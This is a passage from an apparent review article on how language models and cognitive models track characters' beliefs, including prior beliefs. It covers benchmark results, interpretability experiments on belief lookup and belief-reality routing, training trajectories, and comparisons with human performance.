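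Scores on DynToM have risen too. In *Beyond Large Language Models*, Wang and Tong (2026) tested Gemini-3.8-Flash on 1,420 DynToM questions from 20 stories. It scored 84.35%, above the students' 77.7%, although the students had answered a different sample. But it scored only 43.75% on questions about why a mental state had changed. Wang and Tong's own system, which uses a language model to work through a character's interpretations and feelings event by event, scored 97.5% on those questions. Wang and Tong have an interest in showing that other systems struggle, but the gap between Gemini's two scores is hard to dismiss.

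Wang and Tong also wrote pairs of histories that differed in one important detail and then continued with identical events. The detail should have kept the character's state of mind different in the two versions. Gemini-3.8-Flash preserved a weaker form of the difference. The predictions of GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the second history gradually moved towards their predictions for the first. Later events may have outweighed the earlier detail, as in a recency effect. But the models were predicting the character's next thoughts and actions, so they could have made these errors without losing track of what the character used to believe.

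Small open models still do badly. Saxena and colleagues gave 3,000 DynToM questions to three of them, and GPT-oss-20B scored 13.0%, no better than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7%, which rose to 32.6% when the prompt included up to four answered questions about the same story. Those answers may have shown the model what kind of response the test required, or given it more information about the story. Training the model on the same answered questions raised its score by only one percentage point.

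There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on DToM-Track or any similar set of prior-belief questions. Gemini's overall DynToM score is not a substitute, because it combines questions about single scenes with questions about change, and neither kind isolates beliefs that a character has since abandoned.

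## What neural networks store about other agents' beliefs

Test scores do not show why a language model gives Sally's current belief when asked for her earlier one. To find out, researchers need to know what the network stores and which part of it produces the answer.

### Early networks that predicted agents

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict an agent's behaviour from its past and current journeys. Training on many agents let ToMnet make general predictions that it could quickly adapt to a new agent. It also correctly predicted what an agent with a false belief would do. In that test, the agent's goal moved while the agent was completing an earlier task, much as in the grid test that Nguyen and Gonzalez later used.

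According to *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), ToMnet compresses an agent's whole history into one list of numbers that represents the agent's character. It has no separate record of what the agent believed at each moment. Such a summary can capture a lasting preference but soon loses details from long ago.

### A right answer from a shorter memory

Other early networks had an explicit memory. A memory network stores each sentence of a story as a separate entry. To answer a question, it weights each entry by its similarity to the question and uses the weighted combination.

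Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, tested such networks on Sally-style episodes about milk in a fridge or a pantry. Each network trained on 10,000 examples. On stories with only one episode, the best version of each network answered every question correctly. The harder stories had four episodes in a row, followed by one question.

The hardest question was where Sally would look when she had a false belief. The best memory network answered it correctly 5.1% of the time when its memory could hold 50 sentences. When Nematzadeh and colleagues cut the memory to 10 sentences, the network's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

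The shorter memory's ten entries hold at most two episodes, so it had dropped most of the irrelevant sentences and made the hard stories similar to the easy ones. The network had not become any better at reasoning about Sally, and the 97.5% result does not show that it could keep track of a false belief through a long story.

A short memory also discards information the network needs to answer questions about the past. The answer to "Where was the milk at the beginning?" may be in the first episode, so the researchers had originally made room for 50 sentences. Even with the full story available, none of the four types of network they tested reached their 95% pass mark on this question.

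| Network | How it stores the story | Accuracy on "Where was the milk at the beginning?" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network | One entry per sentence | 93–94% |
| Multiple Observer | An extra memory for each character, containing only what she was present for | 91–93% |
| Recurrent Entity Network | A running record of people and objects, updated sentence by sentence | 74–76% |
| Relation Network | Every pair of sentences, compared with the question | 35–79% |

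Nematzadeh and colleagues conclude that these networks cannot handle past, present and believed states of the world at the same time. That seems too strong for the first two networks, which only narrowly failed this question. It fits the Recurrent Entity Network better, because its constantly updated record favours the latest state. The question was also about where the milk had been, and no question tested whether the networks could report what Sally used to think.

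The Multiple Observer network used sentences that its designers had already sorted by who was present, but it still answered only 56% of the hardest questions correctly. Having a record of the events Sally witnessed was therefore not enough for the network to predict where she would look.

### Retrieving episodes

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' 2023 network, ToMMY, stores each moment of an agent's past journeys as a separate memory. To make a prediction, it picks ten moments from the current journey that resemble the present situation and uses them to search the stored memories. Each memory gets a weight proportional to e^(similarity/β), where a smaller β concentrates the weight on the closest matches. ToMMY's retrieval has the same form as ACT-R's but uses similarity instead of activation, so old memories do not automatically fade.

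The harder false-belief test takes place in three rooms, and the observer can see only the room that the agent is in.

1. The agent starts in a room with several keys and sees where they are.
2. It walks through a room of coloured balls, which are irrelevant.
3. In the last room, it finds a box whose colour shows which key it needs.
4. While it walks back, the keys may change places.
5. It re-enters the key room. The observer can now see where the keys are, but the agent may not have noticed the change.

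To predict where the agent will go at step 5, the observer has to remember the colour of the box and the original positions of the keys, despite irrelevant events before and after the visit to the box. ToMMY predicted the agent's path more accurately than ToMnet. In the examples examined, ToMMY gave most weight to the moments when the agent was in the key room and the box room.

These weights suggest that ToMMY used the right memories, but the developers did not check this by removing or changing the memories. Like Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer, ToMMY may have learned a pattern in where agents go without representing what they believe. The task requires memory of an old location, but it tests a current false belief because the agent still believes the key is there.

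### How a language model looks up a belief

Researchers have to find out how language models distinguish one character's beliefs from another's, because the models are not built with a separate memory for each character. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal activity, and revises this list layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

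The simplest way to examine a network's internal activity is with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study of two models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Probes could read both what a character believed and what was true. But a probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it when it answers.

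Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and changed the model's internal activity to see how its answer changed. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers found that Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, answers in the following steps.

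1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the jar and the beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
2. It copies the labels of the character and the object to the drink that belongs with them. The activity at "coffee" now links the second character, the second object and the second drink (layers 33 to 38).
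3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their labels to the last token before the answer. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and brings back that drink's own label, "second".
4. The model uses this label to find the word "coffee" and bring it back as the answer (between layers 52 and 56).

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, one copy of a label stays with the stored information, and another goes to the place where the model will use that information. The model retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

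### Swapping the model's activity

To test step 4, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the cup contained tea. They then copied the last token's activity from this run into the run on the original story, and the result depended on the layer.

| Layers at which they copied the activity | Answer to the original question | What the copied activity must have contained |
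|---|---|---|
| None | Coffee | – |
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" is the most informative answer because it is wrong for both stories. The model applied the copied label "first drink" to the original story, where the first drink was beer. If the copied activity had contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

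Prakash and colleagues ran a similar test on the earlier binding step. When they swapped the labels stored at the two drinks, the model looked up the wrong drink and answered "beer". These experiments show that the labels help cause the answer, which neither a correct answer nor a successful probe could establish. They found the same mechanism in two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

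In other stories, a sentence stated whether one character could see the other. The correct answer to "What does Bob think is in the cup?" is "coffee" if he can see Carla and "unknown" if he cannot. The model stores a label at the sentence about who can see whom, then uses it to retrieve information about the character being watched. Copying activity from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he cannot changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Between layers 24 and 31, this worked only if the researchers replaced the activity at both the sentence and the question, as expected if two copies of the label have to match.

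In the stories where nobody sees anyone else, Carla believes the cup contains what she put in it. The model could answer correctly using only a record of who filled what, so those stories are weak evidence that it represents beliefs. The stories that specify who can see whom are better evidence, but Prakash and colleagues are not certain what information the model retrieves in them. The process resembles retrospective attribution because the model records events while reading and retrieves the relevant ones once it has the question.

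The stories also never require a character to replace one belief with another, because each object contains only one drink throughout. The researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the mechanism explains the model's successes better than its mistakes.

### Choosing between belief and reality

A model also has to choose between what a character believes and what is true. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters store both colours in the same form and select between them with a different part of their activity, which the researchers call a router.

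The stored colour was not specific to beliefs, since a part of the activity that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality almost as strongly. The results were similar, and involved the same part of the activity, whether the text stated the belief or the model had to infer it from what Anna had seen, even though only the inferred belief depended on who could see what.

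To find the router, Steele and colleagues took the model's activity on a text about someone's belief about a different object, which involved a third colour. They copied a small part of that activity into the end of the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the model normally completes with the real colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the third colour. The copied activity had therefore changed whose version of events the model reported without supplying the colour itself.

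A search for activity that changes a model's answer might find something the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the routers without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

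Suppose Anna thinks the cup is blue when it is really red, and a model wrongly answers that she thinks it is red. The model may have lost the information about her belief, or it may have selected the cup's real colour instead of the one she believes. A test score does not distinguish between these errors. These experiments show that a model can make the second error while still storing both colours. In a person, that error would look like egocentric bias.

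Related evidence suggests that beliefs and facts compete in language models. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. The system gave Pythia-1B, a small language model, facts together with someone's mistaken belief about them. Switching off one attention head lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy on the belief from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others lowered its accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised its accuracy on the belief to 100%.

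Wang and colleagues liken models' mistakes about what the person believes to egocentric bias in people. The rise to 100% seems to fit this comparison, since the model reported the belief better when it was worse at giving the facts. But the prompt in their main example mentions only the mistaken answer, so a model that could no longer recall the fact might copy that answer. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by including both colours in every text that contrasted a belief with reality.

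### What appears first in training

Researchers can also test copies of a model saved at different points in its training, as Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did with two model families, Olmo2 and Pythia, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In one of their 192 passages, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The model then completes a sentence about where David thinks the wine is or where he goes to get it. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the garage and the fridge.

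The Pythia models, which were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, stayed at about chance even with 12 billion parameters. The two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were trained on roughly 4 to 5 trillion tokens and began to improve late in their main training. The smallest Olmo2 model did not, although it was trained on a similar amount of text. Success therefore seemed to require both a large enough model and a lot of training.

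Rivière and colleagues also asked about the events themselves. Olmo2-13B generally learned to identify where the wine was at the start and at the end before it did well on questions about David's false belief. This order makes sense if tracking events is a first step towards tracking beliefs, but it does not show that the model uses event tracking to track beliefs. The researchers measured only the model's outputs, so the two abilities could have developed separately.

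Some results are hard to reconcile with a coherent understanding of the story. Olmo2-13B often correctly identified Marta as the person who had moved the wine, but it also tended to name her as the person who had first put it in the garage. It often predicted that Marta would think the wine was in its old location, even though she had moved it herself. This mistake was more common when David had a false belief.

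The wording of the last sentence had a large effect. The table gives Olmo2-13B's accuracy averaged over its main training.

| How the passage ends | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the..." | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the..." | 29.5% | 78.1% |

The word "thinks" made the model more likely to choose the old location whether or not David had seen the move. Part of its apparent success with false beliefs may therefore come from associating "thinks" with being mistaken. Later training to follow instructions and give preferred answers improved the model's performance on false beliefs in passages without "thinks".

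Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-1B could report a stated belief by training step 2,000 of 143,000. It took longer to learn to state the fact when someone's belief contradicted it. The Pythia models could repeat a belief from the prompt but not infer one from a story, probably because repeating is much easier.

### What happens to information that has been replaced

None of these experiments tests what happens to an old belief when a character changes her mind. The closest evidence is about plain facts and users' requests.

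Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models lists of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. CodeLlama-13B seemed to gather the relevant information all at once, once the text showed which box mattered, and it did not work through that box's earlier states in order. They found no sign that it kept an up-to-date record of every box. At the end of the text, probes could accurately read the contents of the box in the question, but not the locations of objects in general.

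The model handled removal by marking the object as removed, without properly recording which box it had come from. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause mistakes. If the hat is in Box 3, an instruction to remove it from Box 0 should change nothing, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the hat in about two-thirds of the smaller model's mistakes.

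If models treat abandoned beliefs the same way, a mark that stops them from giving "basket" as Sally's current belief might also suppress that answer when they are asked what she believed earlier. This could help explain why some models scored below chance on DToM-Track's prior-belief questions, but nobody has tested it.

Other evidence suggests that models keep the old information. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in conversations where a user changes a request, such as one for a restaurant booking. Across 304 such changes, probes could still read the old value with 87% to 90% accuracy at the point where the user first stated it. They could read the new value about equally well where the user stated that one. But at the point where the model was about to act, probes were close to chance at identifying which value was current.

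The old value also continued to affect the models' behavior. Dokme and Heck hid the part of the conversation where the user had stated a value and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for that value. The reduction was 14.7 units of log-probability when the value was still current and 6.3 after the user had replaced it. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the old statement than on the new one.

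The old value survives partly because of how these models work. Later words cannot change the activity at earlier ones, so "basket" remains when "box" arrives. In the mental files account, by contrast, an observer might overwrite "basket" with "box" and lose the old value. If the text stated the old belief, a language model that fails a prior-belief question about a short conversation has probably failed to select that belief rather than lost it.

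*Transfiver* (2026) illustrates this difference between having information and using it. The system keeps replaced entries in an external record. In 44 conversations where a user had changed a value, the old entry was visible to three models in 31 cases, but they recovered the earlier value in only 14 to 17. When the system left replaced entries out of the prompt, the models recovered none.

No published study seems to examine how a language model internally retrieves a belief that a character has given up. Nguyen and colleagues ask models about such beliefs in DToM-Track but score only the answers. The nearest study of internal activity, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) by Steele and colleagues, found that a router for one kind of context, such as a belief, a painting or "yesterday", could partly control the others. This suggests that models may select beliefs and past facts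 in much the same way, but none of the nine contexts the paper lists is a belief that someone used to hold.

Copying a model's internal activity from one question to another could test whether it selects the time of a belief separately from the belief's content. The model would read that Sally thought the marble was in the basket until Anne told her it was in the box. Researchers would then take activity from a question about someone else's earlier belief and copy it into a question about what Sally thinks now. If the answer changed from "box" to "basket", the copied activity would have selected the earlier time without supplying the location. Repeating this on questions about earlier beliefs that the model had answered wrongly would show whether it could answer them correctly once the right time was selected.

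## Comparing computational models with people

A model can give the same answers as people but reach them differently. Most studies of language models and people compare only their scores, so they can't show whether a model also makes the same mistakes as people or takes longer on the same questions.

### Matching answers and matching computations

When people see Sally walk to the basket, they conclude that she thinks her marble is there. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes whether a model given the same scene reaches the same conclusion from whether it uses the same computation as people. The paper compares this with multiplication, where a program can give the right answers by looking up every product in a table, without multiplying anything.

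They also describe a narrower claim, that the shared computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, as inverse planning does. People might instead, for example, imagine what they would do in Sally's place. A language model that did the same would share the human computation without using such a theory.

Hu and colleagues think this distinction explains much of the disagreement about whether language models have theory of mind. Researchers who say the models have it mostly rely on the models giving the same answers as people. Researchers who disagree often alter a test slightly and treat the resulting mistakes as evidence that the models' computation differs from people's. Both groups could be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, because nobody could write a test for every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

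### Passing or failing for other reasons

A test of theory of mind always measures other things too. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a model on questions it used to get wrong, so Hu and colleagues recommend using open models, which stay the same while researchers test them.

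Failures are just as hard to interpret. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Several language models correctly answered that she would think it contained chocolate, but they gave the same answer when the bag was made of transparent plastic. The models may have ignored what Sam could see, or failed to connect "transparent" with seeing the contents. People also did worse on altered stories like this, although not as badly as the models.

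The wording of a written story can also hint at an answer in a way that a puppet show would not. In one test item, a hard drive contains only audio files but is "confusingly" labelled "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" hints that somebody will be confused, which may push a model towards answering that the engineer believes the label.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers identify these extra demands, add control questions that share them, and give the same items to people. A suitable control for a prior-belief question would be a question about an earlier fact, such as where the marble was before Anne moved it.

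### Does GPT-4o use a single theory?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for the computation itself. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and they tested GPT-4o for three signs of one:

- **Coherence:** its predictions combine a person's beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way.
- **Abstractness:** its answers carry over to a different situation with the same structure.
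- **Consistency:** the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

A model could pass the tests of abstractness and consistency with a theory quite unlike the human one.

In the first task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o was given what Jason believed about each container, which fruit he liked and what was really inside, and predicted which container he would open. Muchovej and colleagues tested all 243 combinations and compared GPT-4o's predictions with rules for a rational agent, and with simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

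GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with the full rules, which suggests that the predictions were coherent. The task is easy, because the full rules choose the nearby box 85% of the time. But GPT-4o's predictions agreed less well with a rule that always chooses the nearby box, so GPT-4o must sometimes have correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room.

The second task is the same problem set at a film festival, where the character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. The full rules again matched GPT-4o's predictions best, but less closely than in the first task. The next-best rules left out beliefs.

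If GPT-4o applied the same theory to both situations, its answers about the fruit should almost perfectly predict its answers about the films. They came close to doing so only when it was inferring beliefs.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two situations |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, given the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, given the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
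| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 |

Muchovej and colleagues do not report how people answer these questions, so it is hard to judge how low these correlations are. Somebody might reasonably expect Jason to walk 50 steps for an apple but not to wait an hour and a half for a romance, and that person's answers would also differ between the two situations.

The consistency test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within one situation. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes. If it is then told that he crossed the room, it should infer that he thought the box contained nothing he likes. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out which mental states GPT-4o's predictions implied, then compared these with the mental states it inferred when asked directly. A more lenient check required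 only that GPT-4o would predict the observed action from the mental states it had inferred. GPT-4o failed both checks in both situations.

This is better evidence against a single causal model than a low test score would be, but it concerns only one version of GPT-4o, tested in November 2024. The researchers expect other language models to fail too, but did not test them. They measured the probability GPT-4o gave each answer, so the results don't show whether a newer model that reasons at length before answering would be more consistent. People may not be perfectly consistent either.

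### The same tasks for people and models

*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) tested people and a version of GPT-3 on six kinds of task. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the results show why average scores are not enough to compare models with people.

| Task | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 74% | 83% |
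| Mental states nested up to seven deep | 73% | 84% |
| Explaining characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Explaining sarcasm, white lies and similar remarks | 83% | 86% |
| Deciding whether a remark is a request | 50% | 63% |
| Interpreting "some" in light of what the speaker knows (two experiments) | 25%, 45% | 59%, 73% |

The request task used remarks such as "it's cold in here", which could be a request to turn on the heater. Such a remark is less likely to be a request if the speaker knows that the heater is broken. People took this into account, but GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, regardless of what the speaker knew. It was still right half the time, and its score was not significantly different from people's, so a reader who saw only the scores could conclude that GPT-3 performed like a person on this task.

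Jones and colleagues therefore also tested whether GPT-3 could account for the pattern in people's answers. They first predicted people's answers to the false-belief stories from the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two locations. Adding whether the character had seen the object move improved these predictions, so people were using this information in a way that GPT-3 did not capture.

The human score of 83% is also hard to use as a benchmark, because it covers only people who remembered where the object had been. Of 1,156 people who read a false-belief story, the researchers excluded the 513 who were wrong about where the object started, where it ended up, or both. This removed inattentive people, but also people who had paid attention and forgotten. People could not look back at the story when they answered, whereas GPT-3 still had access to all of it. The score is therefore a poor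 measure of how often forgetting causes mistakes.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the false-belief comparison with 41 open models. In 14 of them, the answers depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. But none of the models fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers, and the best accounted for only 26% of the variation in those answers between passages.

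The largest models that Trott and colleagues ran themselves were small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But a higher score would not necessarily make them better models of people. People get 17% of the questions wrong, and a model that answers every question correctly can't explain those errors.

The same study shows how language models can give psychologists a hypothesis to test in people. Like Olmo2-13B in the study by Rivière and colleagues, the models were more likely to attribute a false belief after the word "thinks". Trott and colleagues looked for this bias in people and found it. The bias in people was well within the range found in the models, so people could in principle have learned it from patterns in language. What John had seen had a larger effect on people than on any model, which suggests that this effect depends on more than patterns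 in language.

### Predicting people's choices

Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024), in *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, compared language models with a model based on human memory. They used data from 400 people who each played 40 rounds of a game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players had to find the most valuable of four targets and lost points for every step. In complex grids, a less valuable target was much closer to the start. Some players saw a map of the grid, while others saw only one square at a time.

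After each round, the models predicted the player's next route from the routes so far. The memory-based model was instance-based, like the observer in Nguyen and Gonzalez's 2021 study. The language models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 70B, also received the rules of the game as input. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which target the player would reach.

| Game | Instance-based model | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
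|---|---|---|---|
| Map, simple grid | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| Map, complex grid | 56% | 59% | 52% |
| One square at a time, simple grid | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| One square at a time, complex grid | 38% | 60% | 54% |

In the first ten rounds, the instance-based model predicted the target better than either language model. The language models later matched or outperformed it as they received more examples of each player's routes. Overall, Mistral's predicted routes were the closest to people's in all four versions of the game.

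These results do not show that Mistral works more like a person. Players who have found a good target tend to go back to it, so a model could predict later rounds well by copying the previous route. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the models with a simple rule like this. The instance-based model makes worse predictions in some conditions, but its explicit steps make its mistakes easier to learn from. For example, when players could see a map, it explored less than they did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such caution to the model's giving every move on a route equal credit for the outcome. A modeller could change that rule and test the model again.

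The experiment measured people's own actions. Nobody asked them to predict another player's actions or report that player's beliefs, so the results do not show which model better describes a human observer.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predicting what a partner will do ("literal theory of mind") from adapting to that partner ("functional theory of mind"). Most tests measure only prediction. That may be enough for testing people, if they normally act on what they expect, but Riemer and colleagues found that language models often do not act on their predictions.

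In their simplest experiment, each language model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Each win added 1 point and each loss subtracted 1. The best strategy is to work out the partner's move and then beat it every time. The researchers measured how many points per round each player fell short of this strategy. A player choosing at random would fall 1 point short per round on average.

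| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Points lost per round | Points it would lose by acting on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted its partner's move but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. The newer Llama-3 70B lost 0.24 points per round even when Riemer and colleagues gave it the partner's actual next move.

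The reasoning model, by contrast, played almost perfectly but often predicted the wrong move when asked. However, it did badly in this game against a partner whose strategy resembled tit-for-tat, losing 0.91 points per round. A model's answers about a partner, right or wrong, therefore don't reliably show how it will treat that partner.

Riemer and colleagues compared the models with a learning program, not with people. According to *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people can adapt to an opponent's strategy by changing how many levels of "she thinks that I think" they consider. People's answers may also not match their actions. In the sefo task, for example, three-year-olds seemed to act on a false belief that children of that age usually cannot report.

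The same method could test how people and models track a partner's change of mind. The partner would switch from always playing rock to always playing scissors, and the experimenter would measure how long the player took to adapt. The experimenter would then ask what the partner used to play, to test whether the player remembered the old strategy.

### Language models as tools for studying people

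In *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, Frank and Goodman (2025) argue for using AI models in psychology. They point out that these models can take in much the same material as people. This is an advantage over the hand-built ACT-R and food-truck models. A language model can read the story itself, so researchers can run the same experiment on the model and on people.

Frank and Goodman's two conditions are that researchers train the models on roughly as much data as a person receives and test them with careful experiments. The language models in the comparisons above do not meet the first condition. As Jones and colleagues note, such models are trained on far more words than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so their success does not show that a child could learn about beliefs from language alone.

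Training new models would allow experiments that nobody could do with children. Hu and colleagues suggest training some models on text that contains words such as "know" and "believe", and others on text without them. If only the first group learned to handle false beliefs, that would support the idea that these words help people learn about minds. Because the result would be evidence about what a network can learn, researchers would still have to look for a corresponding effect in children.

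The main objection is that a working model is not a theory. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest argue that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the systems they build for theories of cognition, or even for minds. They also criticise psychologists for weak theories and for relying too heavily on experimental tasks and tests for effects. Combining the two fields could make both problems worse. For example, if psychologists can't explain how people answer a question about beliefs, a network that gives the same answers for equally obscure reasons does little to help them.

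This objection is convincing when the only evidence is a matching score. It is weaker when researchers use a model to find a hypothesis and then test it on people, as Trott and colleagues did with "thinks". The theory is then the claim about how the wording affects people, which could be right even if the language model works quite differently from a human mind.

### What each kind of model predicts

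Bayesian and memory-based models can be compatible, because an observer could reach roughly Bayesian conclusions and still forget some of them. They conflict when they predict different answers, for example after a long delay.

Language models are harder to compare with people because they do not come with a stated prediction, so researchers have to run each one to see what it does. Different models often behave differently. They also have no obvious equivalent of response time. Reasoning models write more before answering some questions than others, but it would take an experiment to show whether people are slower on the same questions.

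The table summarises the predictions for beliefs attributed to others. For language models, it gives what tests have found so far.

| Model | Response time | Order effects | Prior-belief questions | Typical errors | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-based (ACT-R, instance-based) | Longer for less active memories and for extra retrievals | Usually recency, unless the older memory has had more use | The newer belief often comes to mind instead, but less often after a delay | Retrieving a competing memory or using a familiar but wrong strategy | **Errors:** yes; Arslan and colleagues correctly predicted five-year-olds' most common mistake. **Response time:** adults did not show the extra delay for false beliefs that one model implies. **Order and prior beliefs:** no |
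| Exact Bayesian | No prediction | None if the belief stays the same; later evidence counts for more if it may have changed | Equally accurate after any delay | Only mistakes that the evidence makes reasonable | **Inferred desires and beliefs:** yes, in the food-truck experiments. **Order and delay:** no |
| Bayesian with a few hypotheses (particle filter) | No fixed prediction | Primacy | Worse after new evidence, but not after an empty delay | Being too sure of an early belief | No |
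| Language models | No direct prediction | Vary between models and tasks | Less accurate than for current beliefs in six older models | Attributing too many false beliefs after "thinks"; giving the real state of affairs instead of a belief | **"Thinks":** yes; Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people. **Prior beliefs:** no; DToM-Track has no human comparison |
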